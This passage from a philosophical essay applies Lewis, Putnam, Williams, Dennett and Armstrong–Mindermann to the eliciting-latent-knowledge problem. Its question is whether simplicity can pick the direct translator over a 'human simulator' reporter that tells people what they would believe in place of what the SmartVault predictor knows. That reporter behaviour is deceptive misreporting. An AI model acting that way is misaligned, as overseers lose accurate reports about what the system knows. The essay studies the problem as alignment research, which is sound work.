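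The exchange between Putnam and Lewis applies to training a reporter. An engineer could train the reporter to answer "yes" when asked whether its dictionary is natural, but this only adds another label, which the reporter can fit by reinterpreting "natural". The engineer could instead add a penalty that depends on the reporter's actual parameters. Reinterpreting a word can't lower this penalty, so it is a constraint in Lewis's sense. This reply to Putnam shows that such a constraint is possible, but not that the engineer has picked the right one.

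### When the simplest interpretation is about numbers

Williams accepts that Lewis can answer the argument from swapped objects, but uses Henkin's construction against him. A swapped interpretation is longer than the ordinary one because people build it from the ordinary one. Henkin's construction starts from the accepted sentences alone, so its result may be no longer than the intended interpretation.

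If everything people find too obvious to question is consistent with there being only n things, Henkin's construction gives a model made entirely of the numbers below n. Someone could write out this model by brute force, listing the numbers each predicate applies to. With 10^12 things and 10,000 predicates that each apply to one thing at a time, the list has at most 10^16 entries.

The list's length doesn't depend on physics, but the length of the intended interpretation does. Lewis's scheme defines "human" and "table" in terms of the most basic properties. Williams imagines a series of worlds that match ours from the quarks up. In the first, quarks consist of smaller particles; in the next, those particles have parts of their own, and so on. Each added layer lengthens the definitions. Suppose they take 10^10 symbols in a world where quarks are basic, and become ten times longer with each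 layer.

| Layers below the quarks | Intended interpretation | Interpretation about numbers | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 10^16 | intended |
| 3 | 10^13 | 10^16 | intended |
| 6 | 10^16 | 10^16 | tie |
| 7 | 10^17 | 10^16 | numbers |

People in the last world talk and act exactly as we do, but on Lewis's account their word "table" applies to numbers. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean and finds the result unbelievable. He adds that nobody knows either length for the actual world, so if correctness depends on these lengths, we can't be sure that our own words aren't about numbers.

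The philosopher Timothy Bays noticed that the accepted sentences must allow that only finitely many things exist, but the construction uses arithmetic, which describes infinitely many numbers. Williams replies that this may stop people from applying the argument to their own language, but that two people who accept arithmetic can still apply it to a third person who has no opinion about numbers. An investigator who interprets a predictor is in the same position as those two people.

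The argument is directed at the version of Lewis's theory that starts from obvious truths. Williams leaves open whether it also defeats the version that starts from conventions linking each sentence to a belief. That second version needs an independent account of what people believe, and an investigator has no such account for a predictor.

Christiano and colleagues object to complexity penalties because the human simulator has a fixed length, while the direct translator grows with the complexity of the predictor and eventually becomes longer. Someone who treats simplicity as evidence can say that it is misleading beyond that point, but someone who makes it part of correctness has to say that the simulator becomes the right translation, even if the predictor tracks the diamond as reliably as before. That is hard to accept, which suggests that description length measured from the lowest level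 can't be the whole standard.

One repair is to allow natural properties above the level of basic physics. A definition of "table" could then start from molecules or solid objects, and extra layers below them would not make it longer. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) discusses a response of this kind under the name macronaturalism. In the earlier paper, Williams thought that solving a problem about meaning did not justify such an extravagant assumption, unless there were independent reasons to believe in these properties. He would have preferred another objective way to separate interesting large-scale properties from contrived ones, and left it to others to find one.

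### Patterns that compress

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers one way simplicity could be part of what makes a translation correct. Dennett held that a pattern in data is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing them point by point.

One of his illustrations is the glider in the Game of Life. A complete record of a 1,000 by 1,000 grid over 1,000 steps takes 10^9 bits. If the grid contains a single glider, its starting position, direction and phase take about 24 bits, and a description of how gliders move might take a few hundred more. Gliders are real patterns by this standard, even though the game's rule is stated only in terms of cells. The test doesn't require defining "glider" in terms of the machine that runs the game, so adding layers beneath the game doesn't change the result.

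Dennett applied the same idea to beliefs. People predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires, which takes far less information than describing every nerve cell. The attributions are sometimes wrong, but a short description with some errors can still be worth having.

If we allow errors, several patterns can be real in the same data. Suppose two investigators describe a predictor's 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts, which would take 10,000 bits to list. Correcting a mistaken forecast requires identifying it, which takes about 13.3 bits.

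| | Description | Mistakes | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investigator | 500 bits | 100 | 1,330 bits | 1,830 bits |
| Second investigator | 1,500 bits | 20 | 266 bits | 1,766 bits |

Both descriptions compress the forecasts to less than a fifth of their length, so both patterns pass. The second description is 64 bits shorter, but the first could be the shorter one in a slightly different language. Dennett accepted this result for beliefs. He thought two substantially different ways of attributing beliefs to someone could both work well, with no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really had.

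Compression is therefore more useful for answering the complaint about layers than for breaking ties. It can rule out a dictionary that combines 500 unrelated variables, because such a dictionary doesn't help describe the predictor briefly. But if the predictor tracks both the diamond and the guard's belief about it, each variable marks a real pattern.

### Knowledge with a limit on length and time

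The definition of L-knowledge uses simplicity for a different purpose, to decide whether a system knows something. Roughly, a system knows a fact if a slightly modified version of the system could report it. For example, someone who owns a book about a fast sorting method can look the method up and use it, but they couldn't if the book were encrypted and they had no key, even though it would hold the same information.

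In symbols, the predictor has L-knowledge of a yes-or-no fact X in a scene if some program that reads the record of its run decides X there, is right in every scene where it decides X, and has a length K and running time T such that

K + log T < L

The left side is Levin's sum. In the three-bit example, a program that reads V as the answer to "the diamond is there" doesn't qualify, because V is wrong in the theft scene. So the correctness requirement excludes translation B, and the sum determines only whether the predictor counts as knowing.

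That decision depends on L. With the costs from the recoding example, reading D from a predictor that stores it takes 2 bits and one step, for a sum of 2. Getting D from a predictor that stores only V and E takes a 7-bit program and about three steps, for a sum of about 8.6. If L = 5, only the first predictor counts as knowing whether the diamond is there. If L = 10, both do. The two predictors make identical forecasts, and changing L does not change either predictor.

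A larger invented example shows that the form of the sum matters as much as the limit. The second question in the table is about a 2,048-bit number that appears on a monitor in the vault and is the product of two primes of similar size. Finding the smaller prime by trial division takes very roughly 2^1,044 steps.

| Question | Length | Time | Sum | L = 1,000 | L = 2,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
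| Is the diamond in the vault? | 500 bits | 2^20 | 520 | known | known | known |
| Does the smaller prime end in 7? | 300 bits | 2^1,044 | 1,344 | not known | known | known |
| Has the thief bribed the guard? | 5,000 bits | 2^30 | 5,030 | not known | not known | known |

Any value of L that counts the bribe as known also counts the prime, although no computer could ever finish the calculation for the prime. The logarithm gives running time too little weight. If the sum used T itself, the vault question would total about a million, the bribe about a billion, and the prime about 2^1,044. A limit of two billion would then give the answers that most people expect. But anyone who makes this change is adjusting the measure to fit a judgement they already had about knowledge.

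The choice of language also matters because, by the invariance theorem, changing it can lengthen a program by a constant. If that constant is 1,000 bits, the sum for the vault question rises to 1,520. With L = 1,000, the same predictor then no longer counts as knowing whether the diamond is in the vault.

If L is high enough, the definition becomes empty, because a program can recognize one particular scene, give the right answer there, and decline to answer everywhere else. If singling out a scene takes a million bits, the program needs those bits, a short routine to check for the scene, and about 20 more bits for running time. Once L exceeds that total, the predictor counts as "knowing" every yes-or-no fact about every scene.

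Requiring the program to be right can also make the definition too strict. A program that is right 95% of the time does not count unless it can detect which cases it gets wrong. A relaxed definition could allow a fixed percentage of errors, but that percentage would be another number to choose.

A defender can reply that crediting the predictor with too much knowledge is harmless. If everything the predictor really knows is also L-knowledge, a reporter that revealed all of the predictor's L-knowledge would be at least as informative as the direct translator. But a reporter can't reveal an answer that takes 2^1,044 steps to compute. It is also only a conjecture that a system whose plans depend on a fact must have L-knowledge of that fact for a fairly low L.

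### Knowledge as whatever lowers the loss

Christiano and colleagues don't expect these difficulties to matter much for the SmartVault. They consider facts such as whether a camera shows what is happening in the room straightforward and objective, and different from claims about what an AI is trying to do. Their informal criterion for knowing X, that the predictor acts on X to lower its loss, doesn't include a measure of simplicity or a limit.

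Each criterion can be met without the other. In the second row of this table, the predictor still computes the diamond's position, although the position can no longer affect the video.

| Fact | L-knowledge, with L = 10,000 | Lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond's position, when it affects later footage | yes | yes |
| The diamond's position behind a screen that never comes down | yes | no |
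| Whether the diamond is an odd number of millimetres from the door | yes | no |
| A fact the predictor relies on, but that takes a 20,000-bit program to read | no | yes |

For the owners, the second row is a serious failure of the loss criterion and the fourth is a serious failure of L-knowledge.

The loss criterion may also need a preference for simplicity. In the three-bit example, the screen is never up in training, so D always has the same value as "D and not S". A predictor that acts on one also acts on the other, and its training loss falls by the same amount under either description. An investigator who says that it acts on D has either examined the mechanism or preferred the shorter description. Examining the mechanism can help only if she has already decided which parts of the network count as variables.

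Supporters of the criterion leave its borderline cases for later, because a method of training reporters first has to work in the obvious ones. People who argue that no method can work can't set the borderline cases aside, because their arguments often rely on cases where it is unclear whether the predictor knows anything.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and abilities

The second argument against relying on simplicity concerns preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer two things at once. One is a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and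 includes all the person's skills and biases. The person's policy π, a complete account of what they would do in every situation, is the result:

p(R) = π

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. Each row of the table predicts this equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants most |
| Nothing in particular | She takes tea whatever she wants |
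| To do whatever she in fact does | She takes what she wants most |
| To avoid whatever she in fact does | She takes what she wants least |
| Coffee | She takes what she wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the entire policy, so more observations wouldn't help. Any reward function still fits, because a planner could ignore its reward and produce that policy anyway. They compare this to David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

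Simplicity looks like the obvious extra assumption, but they show that it doesn't rule out the odd rows. Take any pair (p, R) that produces the policy. Running p on R gives π, so a description of the pair is also a description of π, apart from a short instruction to run it:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Now consider the second row, with a planner that always produces π and a reward of zero. A short program can build this pair from π:

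K(always π, zero reward) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these inequalities show that the second row's description is at most a small constant longer than that of the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth rows. As in every argument about description length, someone could rig a language to give the true pair the shortest description, so the result holds only for languages that express these basic steps briefly.

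Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is much longer. A reasonable pair has to specify each bias exactly, including how its strength varies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must also settle what counts as a mistake, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. If π takes 1,000,000 bits, an odd pair 1,000,050 and a reasonable pair 1,200,000, a simplicity prior favours the odd pair by a factor of 2^199,950.

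Their claim about opposite rewards, as in the first and last rows, is weaker than it sounds. Reversing both the planner and the reward changes the description length by at most a small constant. But if that constant is 20 bits, a simplicity prior could still favour one pair by a million to one, though the proof doesn't show which pair.

One reply is that apparent mistakes may result from making the best use of limited thinking time, perhaps in the environments where humans evolved. If so, a general theory of efficient thinking might supply the planner, and the reward would follow. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely hard in practice and wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. They see more promise in modest assumptions about people, such as starting with a nearly rational planner and adjusting it to fit human behaviour. People often reach similar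 interpretations of one another, so they must share some such assumptions beyond simplicity.

### From preferences to beliefs

Beliefs raise a similar problem, because an investigator can divide a predictor's behaviour into its beliefs and how it uses them to forecast. The second row then corresponds to a predictor with no beliefs, only a rule that turns inputs into videos. This part of the argument applies to beliefs too. The weights already determine every forecast, so adding beliefs to a complete description of the network only makes it longer. Beliefs can shorten only a description that leaves out the weights, as in Dennett's account.

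The argument about opposites doesn't apply to translations, because the labels rule out the opposite translation. If a translation maps "the diamond is there" to D = 0, it gives the wrong answer on every labelled scene. Armstrong and Mindermann have no such labels for preferences. What people say about their own wants is part of their behaviour, and a planner could produce those statements even if they were false.

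Their proof also depends on every pair of planner and reward containing a full description of the policy, which is why no pair can be much simpler than the odd ones. A translation doesn't contain a description of the network. When an investigator measures a translation by K(f | M), its length given the network, two translations that fit the labels can differ greatly in length, and the simpler one may be the direct translator.

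Unlike someone who has only a policy, the investigator can also look inside the network and compare its variables with the world. In the three-bit example, D matches the diamond better than V does, whereas nothing outside a person shows whether a proposed reward function is accurate. But to use this comparison, she has to assume that the predictor's belief is whichever variable best matches the world. That assumption would be wrong for a predictor that is mistaken about the diamond but contains an unrelated variable that happens to match it better.

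For beliefs, the closest counterpart to Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is the claim that the direct translator is longer than the human simulator. Whether that is true depends on the predictor, and checking it would require measuring both lengths.
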